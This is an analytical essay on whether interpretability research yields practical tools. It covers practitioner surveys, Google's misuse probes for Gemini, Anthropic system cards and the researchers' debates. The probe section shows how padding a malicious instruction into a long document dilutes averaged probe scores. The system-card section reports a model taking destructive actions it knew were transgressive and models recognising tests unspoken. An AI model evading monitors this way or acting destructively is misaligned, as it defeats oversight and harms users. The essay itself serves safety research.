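Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who worked with language technology, ten of them in industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight mentioned SHAP, a method built on Shapley values, and seven mentioned LIME, which alters words in a text and measures how the prediction changes. Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. They had trouble judging whether an explanation was good, some of the software was poorly maintained, and the usual methods became infeasible on very large models.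 Most of the 94 people with relevant experience whom the researchers approached did not take part, so the interviews are not evidence of how common such tools are.

One of the 15 interviewees, a data scientist with ten years' experience, said that explanations had helped people understand why a model accepted or rejected a claim. This is a commercial use, far from the laboratories that build large models, and people were presumably deciding whether to accept the model's output. A simpler model might have worked as well. If a few dozen numbers describe a claim, an engineer can train a decision tree whose rules people can read, as another interviewee, in financial services, had done for classifying texts.

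Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods on a recent project. They also had a language model classify 617 papers on the subject from three large machine learning conferences. Side by side, the two surveys show a mismatch between what researchers study and what people use. (Papers and people could both fall under more than one heading.)

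| Kind of method | Share of papers | Share of people who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-based, including sparse autoencoders | 31% | 29.4% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 11.8% |
| Feature attribution | 18% | 70.6% |

The 11.8% is four people. Even that may overstate engineers' use, because 24 of the 34 worked in academia and only six in industry.

Moshkovitz and colleagues claim that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows", but their respondents were fairly satisfied. Of the 34 who had used an explanation method, 15 said it had helped significantly and 11 said moderately. The researchers suspected that satisfied users were more likely to answer, and they pointed to earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Fifteen of the 34 said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had not checked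 whether their explanation was correct. Nine other respondents had used only models that people can read directly, as Rudin recommends. Seven of them said this had helped significantly and two said moderately. This group was very small, but it was more satisfied than the users of explanation methods.

Use of the older tools seems to be growing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, reports that organisations have increasingly used explanation toolkits such as IBM's AIX360 in recent years. Practitioners have also begun to adapt SHAP and LIME to show the features their own clients care about. Industry therefore does use feature attribution, the family of methods that did poorly in many of the earlier trials. There is much less evidence about the use of mechanistic methods. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts some of them for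 non-experts, notes that developers made the existing tools for researchers, and that almost all evidence on how users read explanations concerns other methods.

### Probes in Gemini

Segerie's point about production no longer holds if probes count as interpretability. The work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* informed the probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini to detect users seeking help with misuse. The paper focuses on cyberattacks, which are hard to detect because a malicious request can look very much like a defender's question or an ordinary coding task. If a prompt's probe score passes a threshold, Google can intervene instead of letting the model answer normally.

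Long prompts caused particular trouble. A basic probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose that 20 tokens of a malicious instruction score 4 each, all other tokens score −0.1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.72, so the probe flags it. If the attacker pastes the same instruction into a document of 2,000 tokens, the average falls to −0.06 and the request gets through.

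Google's researchers therefore tried designs that look for the worst passage instead of the average. One of them slides a window of ten tokens along the text and computes, at each position $t$,

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight for how much attention that token deserves. The probe's output is the largest $\bar{v}_t$. In the example it is 4 for both prompts, however much harmless text surrounds the instruction. The researchers could then train on short prompts and still do better on long ones. Training on long prompts directly would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

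A second language model reading every request would have done about as well as the probes, but at a far higher price. At the scale of a public chatbot, that price may determine whether anyone monitors every request. The researchers said their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Google also ran the tests on its own product.

The researchers' backgrounds are better evidence for the value of interpretability research than their method is. János Kramár had worked on Tracr, Arthur Conmy on ACDC, and Neel Nanda on the modular addition network. They knew the field's most elaborate tools as well as anyone, but the tool they helped bring into production was a small classifier trained on labelled examples. For some of the designs they tested, they even used an automated search to choose the architecture.

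### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic's system cards record some use of mechanistic tools on commercial models. AI companies often publish these cards when they release a model, to describe its abilities and their safety tests. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Attribution graphs grew out of the circuits research that Casper had criticised three years earlier as far from any application. The tools contributed to the card's alignment assessment, which covers areas such as sabotage and cheating on tasks. But "experimented" is a cautious word, and investigating a behaviour is different from setting a test that the model has to pass.

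Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". Ordinary tests can show the actions, while the analyses addressed whether the model recognised them as wrong. This is still explanation after the fact, as Segerie had said, but it may be useful. A developer might teach a model to recognise destructive actions, but that would do little for a model that already recognises them.

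It is harder to judge how far to trust the finding, because nobody knew the right answer beforehand, the way researchers do when they plant a flaw themselves. Anthropic could also have looked for signs of such awareness in the model's written reasoning, which requires no access to its activations.

Reasoning text has gaps, which matter most when a model recognises a test, because good behaviour during the test is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 put this recognition into words significantly more often than earlier models, and wrote in the card for Mythos 5 that this model does not always do so. Someone who reads only the transcripts will miss the unspoken cases, while a method that reads activations might catch them. Testers can also make a test more realistic and see whether the behaviour changes, but only if they can build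 a test that the model won't recognise. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretability techniques had "not proven to be consistently useful" when researchers compared them with other ways of reaching engineering goals. They thought one of the most promising directions was to do things that would be hard or impossible by other means, and detecting unspoken awareness of a test may be one of those things.

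The public depends on Anthropic's account of its own models for all of this. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside reading of a later card, found the card thorough and honest about its limits but considered some of its verdicts too confident. This was partly because most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

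Auditors may also use a tool without needing it. On AuditBench's planted behaviours, the best additional tools did not use the model's internals. A company could learn more about whether its own audits need interpretability tools by having two teams audit the same unreleased model, giving only one team access to the model's activations, and publishing what each team found.

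## The defence of interpretability as early basic science

The public evidence shows that engineers make little use of research on circuits and features. Many people who do this research accept that and don't see it as a reason to stop. They regard interpretability as a young science, from which it is too early to demand tools. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers don't yet agree on what the basic parts of a trained network are, how to study them or how to judge a result.
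2. Until they do, benchmarks and practical tasks will favour methods that seem useful over findings that are true.
3. Understanding usually leads to tools in the end, but nobody can say beforehand which ones.
4. Researchers should therefore study whatever helps them understand networks, and funders should not yet judge them by their tools.

### Olah's case

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that researchers in a mature field share a paradigm, a common view of what to study and how, and that researchers without one struggle to be productive. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) thought his account of such "pre-paradigmatic" fields closely resembled interpretability. Researchers from deep learning wanted benchmarks, and researchers from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Both groups used the standards of their own fields and mostly asked whether a method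 was useful, whereas Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether a statement about a network was true.

Early circuits researchers proposed studying a network much as a biologist studies an organism. They began with small circuits because it is hard to make reliable claims about a large network as a whole. A researcher who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when she edits its weights. The researchers set all the weights for the curve detectors in InceptionV1 by hand, following their account of the circuit, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

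This standard is close to Casper's top grade of evidence, which also relies on interventions. But Casper also asks whether a simpler method would have worked as well, which has no bearing on whether an explanation is true.

Three years later, in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah explained that he would not start from the questions that matter for safety and work down, because researchers who do this easily find support for wrong ideas. Suppose one layer of an image classifier detects dog heads, and the layer before it detects snouts, fur and eyes. Researchers who train a probe on the earlier layer will find a "dog head detector" there, because the parts together predict the head very accurately. But someone who studies the neurons and weights can see that the network hasn't yet combined these parts into a head.

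Olah compared this low-level knowledge to the axioms of mathematics. Mathematicians rarely work directly from axioms, but they can go back to them to check a claim. He hoped that an equally firm foundation would let researchers make larger claims about networks safely. His team was working first on superposition, which hides a network's features by spreading them over shared neurons.

He did have a safety goal. Machine learning normally measures average performance, whereas a claim such as "this model will never lie" covers every possible input. A complete list of a model's features might let researchers check such claims one feature at a time. He called this vague and highly speculative, and said it had "a significant chance of not working". He also thought that in a pre-paradigmatic field, researchers learn more by following their own tastes, including their sense of beauty, than by reasoning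 backwards from safety goals.

### Ngo, Segerie and Shah

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reasoned backwards from goals in his critique of Nanda's list. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this was the wrong way to think about new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to give a practical reason for studying astronomy. Ngo thought people concerned with AI safety reason backwards from the outcomes they want too often, and too rarely look for work that gives them feedback and lets them make progress on the problem. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability.

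Segerie answered that this argument "proves too much", because any research programme could claim that its uses are unimaginable. For Segerie, the only way to compare programmes is to examine the plans and difficulties of each. Ngo objected that much of the critique amounted to "I don't see how" some use would work, and that nobody sees how until someone invents the technique.

 

A critic's failure to imagine a use for interpretability is weak evidence that none exists, but the same is true of every other young field, so this gives funders no reason to prefer interpretability. Ngo argued for preferring it because it is the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. Another commenter doubted this and thought that people who want such an understanding should work directly on mathematical theories of how networks learn. Ngo replied that earlier theory of that kind had not helped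 predict the success of deep networks, and that interpretability research had found fundamental things such as induction heads.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, took a middle position. He saw interpretability as a bet on new "affordances", abilities that people could build safety techniques on. For example, two AI systems in a debate might each be able to challenge the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Like Ngo, he didn't try hard to connect today's work to such uses, because he thought nobody could predict which abilities would emerge. But he had become less excited about working out circuits for small algorithmic tasks by hand, since these projects reused well-tested techniques. He wanted more work on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, even where other methods would do better, because researchers who had misunderstood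 the model would fail at the task.

Segerie later partly agreed with his critics. In a review of his post, he wrote that he had been dismissing the real value of understanding how models work.

### Why there might be no tools yet

Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had sorted the possible reasons for the lack of tools six months before Segerie's post. Casper had asked, in the opening post he published as scasper, whether a field that hopes to make advanced AI safe shouldn't already be producing more helpful tools. Greenblatt suggested three explanations:

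- **A missing part.** Researchers have a clear, well-argued plan that needs components nobody has built yet, and they are building them.
- **A hunch.** Researchers feel that this sort of work must help somehow, and keep improving whatever seems to point that way.
- **Other motives.** Researchers find the work interesting, or it brings them status or a salary.

Greenblatt wouldn't worry much about a missing part, because a clear plan explains why there are no tools yet and shows when the work has gone off track. He was somewhat worried about hunches, which could lead people to allocate resources very badly and leave them little way to judge progress. He thought hunches were very common among people who work on interpretability to reduce catastrophic risks, though he didn't think they were clearly a bad bet. He was less concerned about other motives in that group.

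A funder should probably worry most about research based on a hunch, since the researcher can report progress every year without getting closer to a practical use. Casper found the idea of a missing part plausible but said he knew of no detailed plan of that kind. Nanda and another commenter offered Anthropic's work on superposition as an example.

That example has since been partly tested. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool for separating the features that share neurons, worked better than Segerie had expected, and he admitted that he had been too confident. But they reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly, and the classifiers that Kantamneni and colleagues and DeepMind's team built with them performed worse than linear probes. So researchers have built much of the missing part, and it isn't clear that the tools have followed. A defender can reply that the part is still unfinished,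 but each such reply makes the plan look more like a hunch.

### Whether the argument could fail

Olah's scientific claims can certainly turn out to be false. "Zoom In" makes three, which its writers called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of networks, and they correspond to directions in the activations.
- The weights connect features into circuits that people can rigorously understand.
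- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Olah and colleagues compared their claims about neural networks with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought strong claims were worth stating even at the risk of such errors. They admitted that their evidence for similar features across networks was only anecdotal. In a later review, Segerie doubted that a fixed set of directions could account for a whole model, because some features may span several layers or exist only while the model is running.

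Olah also suggested that one sign of success would be a theory of circuits that predicts where the large-scale regularities of machine learning break down. Similarly, a theory of molecules can predict when a gas will condense into a liquid and the gas laws will fail. His example from machine learning was a bump in the curve of a language model's error during training, which induction heads can cause. That explanation came after the bump had been observed, so it doesn't yet count as a prediction.

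In the comments on Segerie's post, Greenblatt proposed the more demanding test of whether researchers can nearly always explain a randomly chosen part of a model well. By "well" he meant that an AI rebuilt from the explanations should perform as if it had received 90% of the original's training compute. He estimated that the work on curve detectors had recovered about half of the performance at stake, which probably corresponds to well under 10% of the compute, because early gains in training take little compute. Most explanations did worse than much smaller models, even though researchers had chosen favourable examples. He thought mechanistic work would probably have to succeed at this level to be useful, and was very far from doing so.

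The claim that tools will follow is harder to test, because it doesn't specify which tools or when. Defenders usually support it with history. "Zoom In" notes that the microscope languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, add that many decades passed between the discovery of cells and quantitative tools such as counting white blood cells in cancer research. Potts lists theoretical physics, number theory and information theory among the fields that people once considered irrelevant.

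These examples show that research that looks useless can turn out to be useful, but they leave out the fields that stayed obscure, so they don't show how often this happens. The wait can also be very long. Hooke's book appeared in the 1660s, more than 170 years before Schwann's claims. If advanced AI arrives within a decade or two, tools on that schedule would come too late to make it safe, as some defenders accept.

 

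Dmitry defended interpretability as early basic science in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie. He thought it very likely that strange and powerful AI would arrive before researchers had even rough ways to track deception inside a model. He rejected the comparison with Galileo's primitive telescope and thought the field looked more like physics in the early twentieth century, when researchers kept finding new ways to probe atoms without knowing which were fundamental. He claimed only that useful results are plausible enough to justify some basic research. That claim is much easier to defend than Olah's, but it gives little guidance on how much research to fund.

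In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent advocate of interpretability, wrote that he was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. People may disagree about what would count as one.

### Casper's six years

Casper never objected to exploration itself. When a commenter on his sequence pointed out that solving toy problems had often led to theories that helped with real ones, he agreed. But he doubted that this would happen in interpretability, and compared the work on toy problems to having people write simple search algorithms by hand and calling it progress toward getting computers to write programs.

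He also thought that toy work should at some point lead to competitive engineering, and in early 2023 he saw no clear trend toward this after six years of circuits research. He thought it plausible, as the same commenter had suggested, that understanding small mechanisms might prove useful in unpredictable ways, but he found the idea "a little hand-wavy". It was also not obvious to him that basic insights would help safety more than capabilities.

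In effect, Casper was asking exploratory researchers for a plausible route from their toy problem to a use. This asks for less than a working tool, and Greenblatt's researchers with a missing part could meet it. Casper was looking for a trend, which should appear long before the final result, even if six years is short by the standards of cell biology. Since then, circuits research has moved closer to use. It has reached commercial models, and Anthropic has used attribution graphs to investigate Claude. Published comparisons give much less sign that it is getting closer to outperforming simpler methods.

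### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott went further in 2025, arguing that interpretability researchers are pursuing the wrong goal. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, they reasoned, someone could probably have built a far smaller model. They also argued that a shorter explanation would leave out the unusual cases, where failures are most likely.

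Hendrycks and Hiscott listed methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different dataset. A DeepMind team spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to handle one task, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that funders should scale down mechanistic work and plan on the assumption that it will fail, though researchers need not stop exploring it.

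The complexity argument is strong against anyone who promises a complete explanation in a paragraph, but the defenders expect a much longer one. Greenblatt assumed that human concepts might shorten a description by a factor of up to 1,000. For a model with a trillion parameters, that leaves at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Nobody would read it all, but people could search it for answers to particular questions. Dmitry pointed out that an engineer can analyse a bridge without tracking vibrations in the steel's crystals, because only a few large-scale quantities, such as heat and strain, connect the two levels. He suggested that networks might divide into levels in a similar way, which would let a monitor for deception ignore most of the detail, but he gave no evidence that they do.

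The track record is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes saliency maps, which do not try to recover a network's algorithm, and the research has lasted "more than a decade" only if they are counted. The BERT case also supports Olah's warning that it is easy to see a pattern that isn't there. But he concluded from this that researchers should work upwards from neurons, and the misleading pattern in BERT came from studying a single neuron.

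### Judging the field by practical tasks

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that some of the field's leading researchers had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks and would now measure progress on proxy tasks. The team included Nanda, who had changed his view of the ambitious programme. Proxy tasks stand in for a goal that matters to the safety of advanced AI, and researchers can use them to find out that they are wrong. A version of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum still allows projects that begin in curiosity, but recommends that researchers start them in a setting that is likely to be useful, limit the time they spend and check the results on a proxy task.

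Leo Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that a mechanistic account makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. David Bau, whose group had produced ROME, answered DeepMind with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which tells a story about Galileo. In Bau's telling, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were already grinding lenses for spectacles when Galileo built his telescope. Galileo showed Venice's senators that it could pick out distant ships, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had long been wrestling with whether the Earth moves, and Bau agreed and revised the passage.

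The Galileo story fits DeepMind's advice at least as well as it fits Olah's. Galileo started with an instrument that people already found useful, and looked for something that would settle a question he cared about. Bau concluded that people should ask what thinking is even if the answer has no practical use. That is a good reason to study networks, but it no longer includes the promise of tools, which would matter most to a funder concerned with safety.

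In the 2026 essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh criticised the use of practical tests to judge interpretability research. He argued that researchers who use a model's internals but judge themselves by a practical score take on extra work and then have to compete with methods that avoid it. In his view, this favours research that beats simpler methods, whether or not anyone learns something about the model. His example was a type of tool in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The describing model can invent reasoning that isn't there, and users can't trace which part of an activation led to which statement.

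The example shows that a tool can attract interest without providing understanding, but not that practical scores have ended research that would have provided it. DeepMind's decision to do less basic work on sparse autoencoders is closer to such a case, but it is unclear whether that was a loss because nobody knows what the work would have found.

Practical tasks also differ in how much understanding they require. A classifier can score well by picking up any pattern that correlates with the right answer. Scoring well this way was harder in Karvonen and colleagues' quiz, where agents had to predict the effect of editing a prompt. No tool helped them, though one that had correctly identified the causes of the behaviour should have, so a practical test can catch the fault that worried Yogesh.

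## Which charges advocates accepted and which they disputed

Advocates accepted many of the critics' facts sooner and more fully than the conclusion that researchers should work on something else.

Researchers at Redwood Research had doubts before the critics published. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt described them in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. During a week's break in a mechanistic interpretability bootcamp that Redwood was running in December 2022, Shlegeris asked himself whether the work made sense and became much more pessimistic. Greenblatt said the team had felt "gaslit somewhat by the literature", which had led them to think that researchers understood models better than they did. He acknowledged that the team might have read the papers carelessly.

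Two months later Casper, posting as scasper, mentioned the same bootcamp as a sign that many more people were joining the field. Greenblatt, a researcher at an interpretability group, replied that he wouldn't necessarily argue for more people and that plausibly "too much effort is going to interp at the margin". He worried more about whether the work was good and well directed. Casper had also called the importance of interpretability tools uncontroversial in AI safety, which Greenblatt disputed for mechanistic work.

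The longest exchange between the two sides was *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion published at the end of that year. Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, defended the field under questioning from Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who had stopped believing in its more ambitious aims.

### Cherry-picked examples

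Both critics and advocates had admitted to some of these problems. Casper wrote that many papers, including his own, put their most favourable examples in the first figure. He also noted that "Zoom In", by Olah and colleagues, acknowledged that a story about neurons that seem to wire together can fail to generalise.

Nanda conceded a more specific point in the discussion. He had cited a "French neuron", which seems to respond to French text, as a sign that models have a structure people can understand. Shlegeris objected that the neuron might do something inexplicable that happens only in French. Nanda agreed that his team "didn't try very hard" to show that the neuron responds only to French. They had tested it on European Parliament proceedings, not on a broad collection of text. He also said there were several French neurons, some of which mattered far more than others.

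His better example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat a word from earlier in the text. Researchers he was supervising had measured how much of the head's effect their explanation covered on ordinary text rather than hand-picked sentences. It covered 77% if they counted anything resembling this behaviour, and 30% to 40% under a more specific account. In random samples of the cases where the head helped most, they found mostly variants of the same behaviour. These tests come close to what Räuker and colleagues had asked for. Shlegeris replied that 30% to 40% was not a complete explanation.

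The argument then turned to how much of a model's performance an explanation must recover. Greenblatt measured this as a share of GPT-4's improvement over a crude predictor that knows only which words are common. He estimated, while saying he should double-check, that an explanation recovering less than 98% of this improvement would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. One recovering 90% could miss every ability that makes GPT-4 more worrying than older models. He therefore thought ambitious uses needed about 99%.

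Nanda called this "a compelling point". He said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he were convinced that it needed 99%. But he thought the two models differed mostly in a few crucial places, which researchers might be able to study directly. He was already fairly pessimistic about listing all of a model's features to prove that none is deceptive, because he thought that would need something like 99.9%. Olah had called this hope speculative. Rohin Shah, Nanda's colleague at DeepMind, shared Nanda's pessimism in the comments, though he wasn't convinced that more modest uses needed 99%.

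Shlegeris and Nanda also disagreed about induction heads, the circuits researchers' best-known discovery in language models. Shlegeris claimed that no heads are "well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction". He guessed that replacing an induction head with a program that does only induction would recover 10% to 20% of what the head contributes, and Greenblatt said this fitted Redwood's causal scrubbing results. Nanda answered that he had never claimed the heads did only induction, and that to him they showed that models are not an incomprehensible mess. Shlegeris's estimate is compatible with that view, but it implies that the name "induction head" describes only a small part of what the heads do.

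By 2025 Lindsey and colleagues were volunteering the concession about their own cases.

### Toy tasks

Shlegeris said that, by his own demanding definition, no interpretability work had ever succeeded on a model trained on a real task. Nanda didn't defend toy tasks. He replied with a list of questions he wanted answered about real chatbots, and was trying to get junior researchers to take on three of them: why chatbots make things up, why they refuse a request, and why a jailbreak works. Shlegeris thought these three were much harder than anything the field had tried, and said he would be "shocked and very impressed" if anyone succeeded.

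Nanda then asked about a partial success, an explanation that covered 20% to 60% of the behaviour and led to a new jailbreak. Greenblatt would count the jailbreak as evidence, but not the mediocre explanation, and he wanted a serious comparison with other ways of finding jailbreaks. Sam Marks was, in effect, aiming for success with a mediocre explanation. In April 2024 he said a core thesis of his research was that even a poor understanding of a model's thinking might be enough for safety applications.

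Nanda's team accepted most of the charge in its late 2025 essay on pragmatic interpretability. The team advised researchers who want to explore freely to start in a setting that resembles important aspects of future systems. It excluded toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, because they are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't carry over. The team wrote that great projects were still possible on these models but had to meet a higher standard. The indirect-object work that Casper had criticised used GPT-2 small, as did Nanda's own example two years earlier.

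Casper conceded less. In a reply to a reader, posted under the username scasper, he accepted that restating old ideas in new terms can be productive, but he still held that the community had done "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems".

### Expert labour

Few advocates addressed this charge directly. Casper had argued that AI safety researchers should prioritise only one type of mechanistic work, automating the search for hypotheses. A reader thought full automation was slightly too high a bar, given how useful human thought is, and suggested asking how fast human effort grows with network size. If effort grew with the logarithm of network size, for instance, a network with a trillion weights would take only a third more work than one with a billion. That is a good target, but the reader did not claim any method had reached it.

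Many researchers accepted the charge about labour in practice by building tools to automate the work, as Conmy and colleagues did with ACDC. Sparse autoencoders removed some of this work but added new work. In June 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team explained on its Transformer Circuits Thread that an autoencoder lists features separately for each token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations for someone to interpret. The team called many of these features "boring" because they track things like syntax. It had tried several workarounds and still found it "unwieldy" to study transcripts this way.

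Its latest attempt was to average activations over each user or assistant turn before looking for features. If 100 features are active at each of 500 tokens, a reader has 50,000 activations to look through. Averaging should make that list far shorter, but it could also obscure a feature that is active for only a few words.

### Missing benchmarks

Nobody in the discussion claimed that the field had good benchmarks, but participants disagreed about whether it needed them yet. Shlegeris wanted each line of research to have either a measure of usefulness that improved over time or a clear argument for its eventual use, and worried about work that had neither. Nanda asked whether it might be enough that something "seems promising", even if he struggled to say exactly what, as long as researchers got some feedback from reality.

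Nanda still saw a use for practical tests. When a reader of the discussion distrusted easily measured goals, for much the same reasons as the defenders of basic science, he replied that researchers find out which ideas work "by seeing if they let you do anything new".

By late 2025 Nanda's team considered measurable tasks essential. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how closely they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. The team now called this a significant tactical error, because nobody could say how much a smaller reconstruction error mattered. It had learned far more from testing whether autoencoders helped with other tasks. For exploratory work, it aimed to know within two weeks whether a direction looked promising.

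Anthropic's researchers did not all agree. Lindsey and colleagues still thought qualitative investigation was the best way to judge a method. Sharkey and colleagues, a group with researchers from both companies, included a section on benchmarks in their long list of unsolved problems.

In 2023, Shlegeris pointed out a problem with a popular kind of benchmark, in which one team trains a model to scheme against its developers and another tests whether interpretability tools can catch it. If the first team can use only simple training methods, the scheming may be much easier to find than real scheming. If it can use any method, it can train the model to defeat the tools being tested, which may then fail even though they would have caught a real schemer. He saw no fair set of rules between these extremes. DeepMind's team later left such models, along with toy models, out of its recommended settings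 for exploration. But it praised the exercise in which Marks and colleagues hid an objective in a model, because finding the objective requires understanding the model.

The lack of good benchmarks also weakens the evidence on baselines. Greenblatt said in the podcast that without really good benchmarks, it's hard to show that complicated methods outperform simple ones. An advocate could use this as a defence, since a method may be better even if no one has been able to show it. Redwood responded by looking for the benchmarks first.

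### Simple baselines

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had guessed that Redwood gave up interpretability because it kept finding that other methods worked better. Shlegeris and Greenblatt largely confirmed this. Greenblatt recalled that when they considered possible uses for a model's internals, there was very often "an easier route" that didn't involve interpretability. In a project on detecting backdoors while a model was running, the team began with sophisticated methods related to causal scrubbing and was slow to notice that simple baselines did better. Very simple methods also worked best in a project on detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

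Redwood's experience counts for more than most testimony because the team had invented causal scrubbing and had good reason to want it to succeed. Shlegeris thought, though, that the group was unusually inclined to dwell on failures, while Nanda looked for projects that would show something good happening, which he called a constructive attitude.

In 2023 Nanda accepted the need for baselines but expected interpretability to do well against them. One participant, habryka, suggested asking a model an innocent question and checking whether neurons associated with murder and deception became active. Greenblatt thought training a probe to detect those things would be more effective. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious first thing to try, but said he would trust an autoencoder feature "somewhat more than a probe" if researchers could find one. He wasn't certain of this, and expected deception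 to split into many subtler features. When his team compared autoencoders with probes on harmful requests, the probes did better.

Marks was already making his exception for tasks without the right labelled data. His example was a bird classifier trained on images with misleading features, such as the background, that the labels didn't separate from the bird. Researchers had worked out roughly which attention heads dealt with texture, colour or location. They removed the heads most likely to carry the misleading information, and the classifier then generalised as intended without better data. Greenblatt guessed that the task was easy enough for the classifier to do even with a large part of the model removed, and that a simpler technique for erasing a concept from the activations might work as well. He admitted he didn't know the paper.

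One of Marks's own methods, which uses autoencoder features to correct a classifier, later ran into a similar problem. When he learned that deleting certain tokens also performed well on the test task, he concluded that the task was easier than expected and became somewhat less confident that the method would work on harder ones. His general argument may still be right, but it needs an example in which someone has tried the simple method first.

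By 2025 DeepMind's team was recommending that researchers start with the simplest method that might work. The view had also spread outside the field. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a guide for outsiders, reports that attempts to use autoencoder-style tools for practical work such as lie detection "generally failed to outperform simpler methods", but adds that the field is starting to feel exciting again.

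### Practical use

Advocates most plainly accepted the charge that current work was not useful. Greenblatt opened the 2023 discussion by saying that current mechanistic work "isn't currently useful" and seemed very far from being useful. Nanda replied that he "basically" agreed that it was not useful for anything people wanted to do outside interpretability. He was less sure about "very far", because it's hard to predict how a young field will develop, but thought this might be a matter of wording.

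Few participants drew Segerie's conclusion at the time. Greenblatt called mechanistic interpretability "a reasonable bet to put some resources in", and was willing to see funders subsidise it for a while, as a government might protect a new industry, provided that researchers eventually compared their methods with others. He said Segerie's post had dissuaded him from writing a similar one. But he thought Segerie had wrongly extended his pessimism about mechanistic work to every attempt to understand a model's internals, and had not made clear that a very speculative bet can be worth some money. Segerie had noted in the post that he deliberately erred toward overly strong claims. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, also disagreed with the post and debated Segerie in public a month later. In the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*,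 Segerie began by arguing that using interpretability to audit a model for deception is out of reach.

Advocates including Nanda and Lawrence Chan told Casper that superposition was to blame for the missing tools. Chan, who had helped to develop causal scrubbing, wrote that superposition "almost entirely" stops researchers from treating features as directions in models with more than one MLP layer. Shlegeris thought this defence was coherent, but said that advocates who use it can't also cite current results as evidence that the field is promising. They have to argue separately that someone will solve superposition.

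Bushnaq doubted the explanation itself. He called superposition "basically not real and a confused concept", and gave an example:

1. A network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail.
2. Its next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers alone.
3. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the second half, using requests for far more than fifty animals. It finds features for "giraffe" and "elephant".
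4. The second half never uses the idea of a giraffe, though. If someone sets the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, it draws a unicorn, even if there were none in the training data.

The autoencoder's features would then describe the animals in the data and miss the variables the network computes with. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that a language model is different because it does a huge number of tasks but roughly one at a time, so any variable will be inactive on most inputs and an autoencoder is a sensible way to look for it.

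Marks and his collaborators had trained autoencoders on a small language model, then trained them again after replacing the model's weights with random ones, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done with saliency maps. The features from the random network looked bad, since most had no obvious pattern and the most interesting ones responded to a single word. Good-looking features therefore probably don't come from the text alone. This doesn't settle Bushnaq's objection, because a trained network could carry the information "giraffe" without using it in its computations.

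### After 2023

Casper returned to the subject on 5 May 2024, when he published ten predictions of what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would and would not do. He assessed them in *EIS XIII* (2024) when the paper came out. He found the paper "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights", but it fell short of his expectations. He was beginning to worry that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's recent interpretability research better than practical safety work did. He described the post as a curt editorial. His method was fairer than his conclusion, because he made his predictions before seeing the results, while the conclusion is a claim about motives, which the contents of a paper can't establish.

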